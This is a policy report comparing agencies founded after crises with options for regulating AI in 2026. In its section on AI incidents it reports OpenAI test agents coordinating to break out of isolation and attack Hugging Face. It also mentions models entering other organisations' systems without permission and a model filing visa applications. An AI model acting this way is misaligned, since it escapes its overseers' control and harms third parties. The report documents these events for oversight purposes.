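The American space program looked bad for years after Sputnik. In August 1958 the first US attempt to reach the Moon ended when the rocket exploded after 77 seconds. NASA's *Historical Resources* lists a failed Explorer launch a week later and Vanguard's sixth failure on 26 September, five days before NASA opened. NASA was not to blame for these failures, but it inherited the people and rockets involved, and its own early Moon probes did little better. Its October 1958 probe never reached lunar orbit, and its December probe fell back to Earth. In March 1959 Pioneer 4 passed the Moon at a distance of 60,000 kilometers. A Soviet probe had come within 5,000 kilometers two months earlier, and another hit the Moon that September.

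An evaluator could reasonably have called NASA a failure on its first anniversary, though its less visible work was going better. It had organized Mercury, its first program to put people in space, within a week of opening, and had chosen the astronauts six months later. Agencies that build complex machines often need years before their results mean much, so comparing NASA's record in 1969 with that of DHS in 2005 would be unfair.

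Making the main space agency civilian did not stop the military from duplicating its work. NACA and the Defense Department first planned to jointly run the effort to put people in space, but they dropped the idea because the White House budget office disliked shared management. The Air Force went on looking for its own reason to send people into orbit. After more than a decade it had found none worth the cost, according to *The History of Civilian-Military Relations*.

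Apollo was also very expensive. NASA's budget rose from $964 million in fiscal year 1961 to $5.25 billion in 1965, about 45 times NACA's last appropriation. The budgets for those five years total $16.8 billion, not all of it for Apollo. In 1965 more than 400,000 people worked for NASA or its contractors. The landing proved that NASA could do what President Kennedy had asked, but not that Apollo was the best use of so much money and talent. Eisenhower had doubted the value of going to the Moon from the start, remarking in February 1958 that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

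### Why NASA did well

Explorer 1 is the best evidence that inherited capacity causes fast success, because the Army put it into orbit in twelve weeks without any reorganization. Vanguard's failures show that an existing team is not enough if it has to rely on an untested rocket. DHS and UKHSA also struggled, despite inheriting thousands of trained people.

NASA's inheritance was easier to use than theirs. Nearly everyone came from one agency, NACA, with one set of rules, and by 1958 much of NACA's expertise already concerned space. The staff also wanted the new mission. In December 1957 NACA's leaders invited younger managers to dinner, without their immediate superiors, and asked whether the agency should move into space. Most were strongly in favor. Where NASA absorbed people with other plans, it had some of the same trouble as DHS. JPL's managers expected to lead in deciding what the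 country would explore, but NASA wanted them in a smaller role, and the resentment lasted for years.

Inherited capacity let NASA start quickly, but to reach the Moon it also needed a goal and money. Glennan was frustrated by the lack of a clear national policy. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him back by the end of the decade. This gave NASA's staff a deadline and a result that anyone could check, and largely ended the argument about what the agency was for. NASA's budget almost doubled in each of the next two fiscal years. Because the goal and the money arrived together, nobody can say how much NASA would have achieved with only one.

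Competition with the Soviet Union made the spending politically possible, but it did not guarantee any agency's success. ARPA faced the same rival and lost half its staff. The space program also might not have gone to a civilian agency. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, says in *DARPA* that "everything was up for grabs" in 1958 and that the Air Force could have come to dominate the space program. Since von Braun's team and much of the technical plan already existed, an Air Force program with the same money might also have reached the Moon, though it would probably have done less open science.

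ARPA's later success had different causes from NASA's. Licklider's office had a good idea, long-term funding and a director who left it alone to pursue work whose value few people could yet see. It had no large inherited workforce and no deadline comparable to Apollo's.

### Building and restraining

An AI regulator could copy some of NASA's methods, such as flexible pay for scarce experts and months of planning before opening, but its task is harder than NASA's in ways that good organization cannot fix.

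NASA paid companies to cooperate, so aerospace companies had good reason to want its budget to rise. By 1965 NASA's contractors employed eleven people for every one on its own staff. Kraemer notes that contracting promised to spread money around the country and give members of Congress a material interest in the program. A regulator, by contrast, imposes costs on companies, so its growth creates opponents. MetLife, for example, had good reason to fight its designation by FSOC in court.

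Builders can also learn by failing. Vanguard's engineers kept launching after repeated failures, and ARPA's managers expected some projects to fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot find out how much corrosion is safe by letting several reactors fail. It also has to treat similar companies alike and explain its decisions, while an ARPA manager could back one scientist over another on a hunch. When a regulator succeeds, an accident doesn't happen, so its supporters have nothing like a Moon landing to point to.

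Industry influenced NASA even though the agency did not regulate it. A review for Kennedy, led by his budget director, David Bell, warned that contractors were hiring away the government's best scientists and engineers, and that too few remained to judge the contractors' advice and supervise their work. The PCAOB and the offshore regulators later faced the same competition for experts.

Restraining others sometimes involves building things, and ARPA's record is directly relevant to that part of the work. Its VELA program developed satellites that could detect nuclear explosions in space and in the atmosphere. This helped make the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 practical, because each side needed a way to catch the other cheating. ARPA could develop the sensors as it would any other technology, but stopping the tests required the governments that had the bombs to agree to a ban.

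## Whether speed itself explains good and bad results

The bodies this report has covered that opened quickly did not consistently do worse than those that took longer, contrary to what critics of hasty reform expect. The table gives the time from the crisis to the opening, counted from Enron's bankruptcy for the PCAOB, the collapse of Lehman Brothers for the two financial bodies, and March 2020 for UKHSA. BSEE, the offshore safety bureau, represents the successors to MMS. "Borrowed" capacity means the body relied on staff who stayed with other organizations. The last two rows are comparison cases that did not follow a disaster. Apart from the dates, the entries are judgments.

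| Body | Months to opening | Designed before the crisis | Inherited capacity | Single measurable task | Power over those regulated | Source of lasting funds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Financial Stability | 1 | Little | Borrowed | Yes | Not needed | Temporary by design | Good: low final cost |
| ARPA | 4 | Partly | Low | No | Not needed | Annual vote | Good, after losing its first task |
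| TSA | 7 | Little | Low | Partly | Strong | Annual vote | Mixed: hired on time, failed covert tests |
| INPO | 12 | Little | Borrowed | Partly | Only through the NRC | Members' fees | Fairly good |
| NASA | 12 | Partly | High | Yes, from 1961 | Not needed | Annual vote | Good |
| PCAOB | 13 | Little | Low | Partly | Strong | Industry fee | Fairly good, weakened in 2026 |
| BSEE | 17 | Partly | High | Partly | Strong on paper | Annual vote | Mixed: slow repairs, merged again in 2026 |
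| DHS | 18 | Yes | High | No | Varies by agency | Annual vote | Mixed: slow improvement |
| UKHSA | 19 | Little | High | No | Not a regulator | Set by ministers | Mixed: failed first audits |
| FSOC | 24 | Little | Borrowed | No | Weak in practice | Levy on banks | Weak |
| Public Health England | No crisis | Yes | High | No | Not a regulator | Set by ministers | Mixed: abolished after eight years |
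| Federal Security Agency | No single crisis | Yes | High | No | Varied by agency | Annual vote | Grew into a department |

If we count the Office of Financial Stability, ARPA, INPO, NASA and the PCAOB as the better five of the ten crisis-born bodies, that group took a median of 12 months to open, and the weaker five took a median of 18. The four slowest to open were all in the weaker group.

This doesn't mean that delay is harmful, because how long an agency takes to open depends partly on the size of the job. Merging or splitting large agencies takes longer than hiring a small staff and is probably harder to do well. If DHS had opened in six months, it might well have done worse.

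A single measurable task predicts success better than inherited capacity does. Both agencies that clearly had such a task did well, and three of the four that lacked one did not. DHS, BSEE and UKHSA inherited plenty of capacity and still did not do well. Willing partners also helped. NASA, ARPA and the Office of Financial Stability all gave money to organizations that were glad to have it. DHS did poorly despite having a design from before the crisis, though Congress created a much larger department than the Hart-Rudman Commission had planned. The source of funds differed little between the agencies that did well and those that did not.

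Ten chosen cases cannot prove any of this. If six features unrelated to performance were each assigned at random to five of the ten bodies, any one feature would have about a 10 percent chance of matching the results in at least eight cases. The chance that at least one of the six would match that well is about 48 percent. The rater also already knew how each case had turned out, which makes a match even easier to find.

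### Agencies created without a disaster

Public Health England (PHE) is the most useful comparison, because UKHSA took over much of its work and answered to the same department. Ministers created PHE as part of a general reorganization of the health service, not in response to an epidemic. PHE still had two problems when the pandemic began. It combined two kinds of work that ministers later separated, and it had no testing system that it could expand quickly.

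Unlike UKHSA, PHE never received an audit disclaimer on its accounts. The last UK public body to receive one before UKHSA did so in 2006, seven years before PHE opened. This is only weak evidence for a slower founding, because PHE never had to account for billions of pounds of emergency testing supplies.

The Federal Security Agency of 1939 took longer to create. Hyman and Kovacic describe it as the outcome of President Roosevelt's "bruising multiyear fight" to reorganize the government. Its programs grew, as Roosevelt had wanted, but that does not show that they performed well.

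Having time to prepare does not guarantee a good start. Hyman and Kovacic also examine healthcare.gov, the website where Americans could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. An existing department had three and a half years between the law's passage and the site's opening in October 2013, but the launch still failed badly. The department had a fixed deadline, so some of the work may have been rushed at the end.

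### Studies of many agencies

Larger samples avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the government's official manual to list 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 were gone, or 59 percent (the paper gives 62 percent, which doesn't match its count). An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies were terminated, but it left out any agency that was both created after 1923 and closed before 1973. A list of famous agencies built in haste probably also omits those that closed quietly.

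Lewis then estimated how various conditions affect an agency's risk of termination in a given year. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders had less power to block its closure.

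Haste could shorten an agency's life indirectly by favoring orders over laws. A president or secretary can sign an order in a day, while a law takes months, but a successor can reverse the order just as quickly, as happened to the offshore bureaus.

Termination is a crude measure, though. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and functions, even when most of its staff carried on. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would count as a survivor in 2025, although its acting head had told staff to stop most of their work.

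Politicians often try to protect an agency from such reversals. Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* examines why they insulate bodies such as the National Transportation Safety Board from presidential control, which they often do to lock in their own policies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) summarizes his work as showing that some insulated agencies do last longer. But *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) points out that if the agencies that last are also the hardest to direct, presidents gradually lose control of the government they are supposed to run.

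Carpenter and Lewis asked when an agency is most at risk of termination. They fitted several statistical models to data on 395 of the agencies, 227 of which were terminated, including one model that let the risk differ freely in each of the first twenty years. The risk started low, peaked at about five years and then fell. The exact peak is uncertain because the estimates for years two and five were too close to tell apart.

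They explain this pattern as learning. Politicians don't know at first how well a new agency will work, and they find out mainly from failures, which are rare. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for more evidence. After a few years they have seen enough to close the worst ones, and the rest are less likely to be closed. The same reasoning implies fewer closures when the government runs a large deficit, because closing an agency costs money in the short term. The data supported this, contrary to the usual belief that tight budgets lead to closures.

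The early peak could also have a political cause, if the coalition behind an agency usually stays in power for its first few years. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party and still found the peak, but support can also shift without a change of party. Politics can also end an agency that was not created in response to a disaster. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it, and a new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

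Neither study recorded how quickly each agency was founded or whether a crisis came first, so neither can test the effect of haste. If a researcher added both facts to the same list of agencies, the data would show whether agencies founded in haste don't last as long, but not whether they perform worse while they exist.

### Repeated reorganization

Haste might also cause harm later, if a rushed design has to be reorganized repeatedly. Hyman and Kovacic note that DHS went through another reorganization when it was only two years old. England has had three new health protection bodies since 2003.

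Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest and Bjorn Kleizen have studied how repeated changes affect public bodies in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium. In *More reforms, less innovation?* (2017), they combined records of every structural reform at 45 bodies with a 2013 survey of the bodies' heads, who rated how well words such as "creativity" and "risk taking" described their organization. The researchers scored each reform from 1 to 3 for severity, divided the score by the number of years between the reform and the survey, and squared the result. A reform with a severity score of 3 therefore counted as 1 if it took place three years before the survey, and as 0.25 if it took place six years before.

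Bodies with more frequent, severe and recent reforms had less innovative cultures, even after the researchers controlled for size, age, type and task. They favor the explanation that staff under threat avoid risks, while managers make more decisions themselves. Because heads might overrate their own organizations, the researchers also lowered the scores of bodies that claimed to be innovative but made little use of practices such as customer surveys, and the result held.

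The study covers 45 bodies at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that governments restructure bodies that are already rigid. It also excludes the founding of each body, so it measures the effect of later upheaval, not of a hasty start.

Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2019), in *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?*, found that intense sequences of reform raised staff absence rates disproportionately. Absence rates are harder to distort than a manager's opinion. The data covered 34 Flemish organizations from 2012 to 2016, according to *Repetitive reform* by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, which also reports other harmful effects of repeated reform in Australia and Norway. If these findings apply elsewhere, a government that opens an agency quickly and plans to fix its structure later should also consider the harm those later changes could do.

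### Three explanations

If haste causes bad results, the damage should appear mostly in work that needs preparation, such as contracts, records and the details of a law, and should fade as the agency catches up. TSA's recruiting contract fits this pattern well, since the agency signed it before anyone knew how many screeners were needed. The missing policy office at DHS and the missing audit committee at UKHSA also fit, because the government could add both later. The Office of Financial Stability is the clearest case against haste as a general explanation, because it was built the fastest and its bank investments made a profit. BSEE is also evidence against it, because the bureau had 17 months to prepare and was still investigating accidents under its predecessor's policies years later.

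If political compromise rather than haste caused the weaknesses, they should appear where opponents had enough votes to demand them, and extra time should not remove them, because the opponents would still be there. The design of FSOC fits this pattern, since Congress left most of the existing regulators in place and gave them seats on the council. The many committees that oversee DHS fit even better, because their members have had more than twenty years to give up their authority and have mostly kept it. But compromise cannot explain UKHSA's accounts or BSEE's old procedures, because ministers chose UKHSA's structure and a single secretary chose BSEE's without having to win over opponents. Compromise also probably improved the bank rescue, because a divided Congress added extra overseers before passing it.

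Some agencies built in haste may have performed badly because their tasks were hard. If so, older agencies with similar tasks should struggle just as much, even if they were founded carefully. The Defense Department's long troubles with its accounts and the Department of Veterans Affairs' long troubles with its health records system fit this prediction. NASA seems to contradict it, because NASA landed people on the Moon, which was much harder than checking a bank statement, a task UKHSA failed to do. The explanation therefore holds only if difficulty means something other than technical difficulty, such as whether other people resist the work and whether anyone can tell that it has succeeded. Even then, the argument is circular if people call a task hard only because an agency failed at it. Outside experts could avoid this by rating how hard the tasks are before they see the results.

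These explanations can all be partly true of the same agency. Haste accounts for much of what TSA spent on hiring, but it probably doesn't explain the failed covert tests of 2015, when the agency was more than thirteen years old. Any workforce would find it hard to spot a rare weapon among millions of harmless bags.

### Change with age

How agencies change over time helps distinguish between the explanations. Management improved at DHS, UKHSA and BSEE, though it took years, and NASA's later Moon probes did much better than its first ones. Nobody outside the government knows whether TSA's checkpoints have improved.

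Some of this improvement may be an illusion, because governments close some of the worst agencies before they grow old. Age also doesn't help with everything, since older bodies in the Flemish study were no more innovative than younger ones.

Agencies often lost power over industry, as FSOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the PCAOB did. Haste explains these losses poorly. An agency that opened too soon should become stronger as it fills its gaps, but FSOC had its full legal powers from the start and used them less over time.

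## Government bodies for AI set up or proposed after warnings

After a series of AI incidents in 2026, the US government created two task forces and reached a voluntary agreement with six companies. It has not created an agency to regulate AI, though bills in Congress would establish one. The best known of these bills would also stop companies from training their most advanced models until the agency was ready.

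### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that can carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

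Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incident when they announced a bill to ban the most powerful AI systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes some of the agents' messages and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July, at most nine days later, so the sponsors may have counted from an earlier step.

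The Trump administration's measures respond to a wider series of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's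 personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Like the office that President Bush gave Tom Ridge in October 2001, the force coordinates existing agencies without taking them over. But Ridge had little power beyond his access to the president, whereas each of the force's leaders already runs an organization. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can investigate an AI company.

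The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started its 120-day deadline for reporting to Trump, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) says the report will assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it will cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

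At the first meeting, the leaders divided up the work. Michael will design a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement. The force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Clayton said David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

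Press reports of the force's charter and first meeting mention no budget or dedicated staff. The White House said it had set up the force for 120 days, so it may not exist after February. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which suggests that the force cannot punish anyone itself.

The force's lack of powers matters most for incident reports. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. But the force's tasks under its charter reportedly include examining whether the law should require companies to report such incidents, which implies that federal law did not already require it. NDTV's *Trump's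 AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Unless reporting becomes mandatory, Michael's warning system will depend on companies choosing to report their own failures.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her objection fits Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute tend to last longer, but a group whose main job is to write a report in four months has little need for a statute.

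### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under the attorney general, lead the task force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

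*The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) summarizes the memorandum. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which kinds to pursue first, and write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The article warns that this could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

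The task force has no new laws to enforce, but its parent department can take companies to court. The memorandum concentrates on people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal gangs and fraudsters. In the July attack, by contrast, nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face. US hacking law mostly covers people who knowingly or intentionally gain access to a computer, so prosecutors could find it hard to apply to a company whose software did something its staff did not intend.

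### The White House accord and its auditors

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The document is two pages long and asks each company that trains and deploys advanced models to set up four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls monitor what models can do during training and use, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
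2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord adds no legal duties, although it says governments may eventually want to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding".

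Auditors under the US AI accord have less support than those who check company accounts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore test similar models in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would have trouble telling which was right. The accord also has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

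On 3 December the signatories met members of the Super Intelligence Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed at the meeting to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies finish the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

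These deadlines are the most concrete result of the government's response so far. Like TSA's hiring deadline, they will be easy to check, but meeting them won't show that the audits work, because a company could hire an auditor who finds very little.

### Bills for a new department

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill uses "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI that would be more capable than people, not as Trump's new name for all AI.

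The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and work with the State Department on international agreements.

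Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that number in less than twelve days, so the pause would affect any company with a large data center.

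The pause would give companies an unusual reason to want their regulator fully staffed. It would also let opponents of AI prolong the pause by blocking the department's budget or appointments.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and outlast the pause, so its definition is important. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard describes the first part of the definition as AI that surpasses people in most fields. A system that equaled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few would fit the summary's wording but not The Standard's. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans, which some people would say existing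 chatbots already have.

People who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar noted that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

An earlier bill, H.R. 9323, would establish a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) dates the bill to 15 June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and lists no cosponsors. The idea of an AI department therefore did not come from the July incident, and senators had already proposed AI agencies in 2023.

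None of these bills has become law. The Senate version of the ban is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The November elections improved their chances somewhat, because Democrats won control of both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has urged her party to make a pause a priority from the first day. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which few laws get.

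### Institutes that began before any disaster

In April 2023, without waiting for a disaster, UK ministers announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million of initial funding. They modeled it on the taskforce that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models and studies their risks, but it is not a regulator and cannot require companies to hand over models, so its access depends on agreements with developers.

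The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department, in November 2023. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. In October 2024 President Biden made the institute the official point of contact for AI companies and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. It had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

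In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump gave a central role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) describes the executive order, in which he asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA runs classified tests to decide which models need this review. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The review is voluntary, so it burdens them little, and they can withdraw if that changes.

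The NSA has hacking experts whom a small civilian institute would struggle to hire. But outsiders can't check the results of classified tests, just as they can't check the results of the TSA's covert tests. The government has also changed its arrangements often. An American developer dealt mainly with the Commerce Department's institute in 2024, and in 2026 also had the NSA's review and Michael's planned reporting system to consider.

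### Relying on existing regulators

The administration favors using existing laws and regulators over creating a new agency. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licenses for new models, and Clayton expects the FTC and the Justice Department to handle wrongdoing.

The G20 reportedly took a similar position in September 2026. *US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026) reports that all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators specifically for AI and favor applying each sector's rules. The article appears to be machine-written, so its account may be unreliable. It also describes the principles as non-binding, which would leave any member free to create an AI agency.

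Sector regulators know how people in their industry use technology. When a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, the government's bank examiners already understand lending, have access to the bank's records and can order it to change its methods. A new AI department would need the same knowledge, access and powers, or would have to keep asking the bank regulators for help.

This approach is weakest for what happens inside an AI company before it sells a system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no bank, hospital or airline was using them, so no sector regulator had a reason to monitor the test. Prosecutors can investigate after such an attack, but to prevent one, somebody has to inspect the test environment beforehand. Under the accord, the companies and the auditors they hire are responsible for that inspection.

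## Whether an AI agency built after a warning would be effective

Congress could create an AI regulator before a serious disaster or wait until after one. It could also rely on existing regulators, or on auditors whom AI companies hire. Each option has supporters, and each is vulnerable to problems that earlier agencies had.

### Four positions

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft law that would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a basis in statute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, at least ten times what CAISI's predecessor received for 2024. The best argument for building capacity early is that money cannot quickly buy trained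 staff and proven methods. The UK could not build a large COVID-19 testing system within weeks, whereas the US Army put a satellite into orbit in twelve weeks because it already had a team and a rocket.

Hardly any politician openly argues for waiting until a disaster. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said only that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The stronger case for waiting comes from the theory Brook and King applied to DHS, that interest groups can block all but small changes until a shock weakens their control. If the theory is right, a bill written in calm times will either fail or become too weak to matter. The U.S. Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, from the 2023–24 Congress, lapsed without becoming law, which fits this theory.

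Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prefers to rely on existing regulators. According to Forkast, he said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The 2008 bank rescue is a good precedent for this view. In that rescue, 48 people could invest more than $150 billion only because other agencies already employed bank examiners.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require outside audits of every company that develops the most advanced models, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Trump favors "self-policing", in which companies arrange such checks voluntarily. Private evaluators can match industry salaries and start work without waiting for Congress to set up an agency. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body,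 noticed the decline of the Peach Bottom plant more than two years before the government closed it.

### How much political force the July attack supplied

The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of the argument for waiting. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, written that month, said such incidents "may force Congress to act". But on 29 July the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its session on AI bills because its members could not agree on a package.

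The attack did make the proposals stronger. Under the June draft, CAISI would have written voluntary standards. By December, Congress had three proposals that were more ambitious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

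The November elections probably helped too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many may have cared more about electricity and water than about rogue AI agents.

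Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the need for Republican votes because it favors "light-touch" rules. Terry Moe's theory of agency design suggests a worse result, in which supporters win the missing votes by accepting narrow powers and extra procedures.

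Winning enough votes without such concessions might take a much worse warning than the July attack. Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry without killing anyone, but the Homeland Security Act followed almost 3,000 deaths.

### Where each option is weak

The table rates how likely each option is to have the same problems as earlier agencies. The ratings are judgments based on the assumption that outside audits stay voluntary.

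| Problem | Build now | Build after a warning | Existing regulators | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law carries unrelated aims | Medium | High | Low | No law needed |
| Merger costs | Low | Medium | Low | None |
| Split oversight | Medium | High | High | No public overseer |
| Activity mistaken for results | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Capture by companies that hold the expertise | Medium | High | Medium | High |
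| Powers that fade | Medium | High | Low | High |

Even a law written in calm conditions attracts unrelated aims. The June draft ran to 269 pages and covered school curricula and teacher training as well as safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was divided because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. This separated the safety rules from the education grants, but a dispute over state laws remained. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. Trahan has since rewritten it to let stricter state laws stand, and Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not signed on to the changes. After a disaster, Congress would have less time to work through such disputes.

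Members are also defending their committees' territory, as they did after Congress created DHS. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring work on AI together. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a similar panel. Committees would compete to oversee a new cabinet department, whereas a regulator inside the Commerce Department would at least start with lead committees that already know its parent department.

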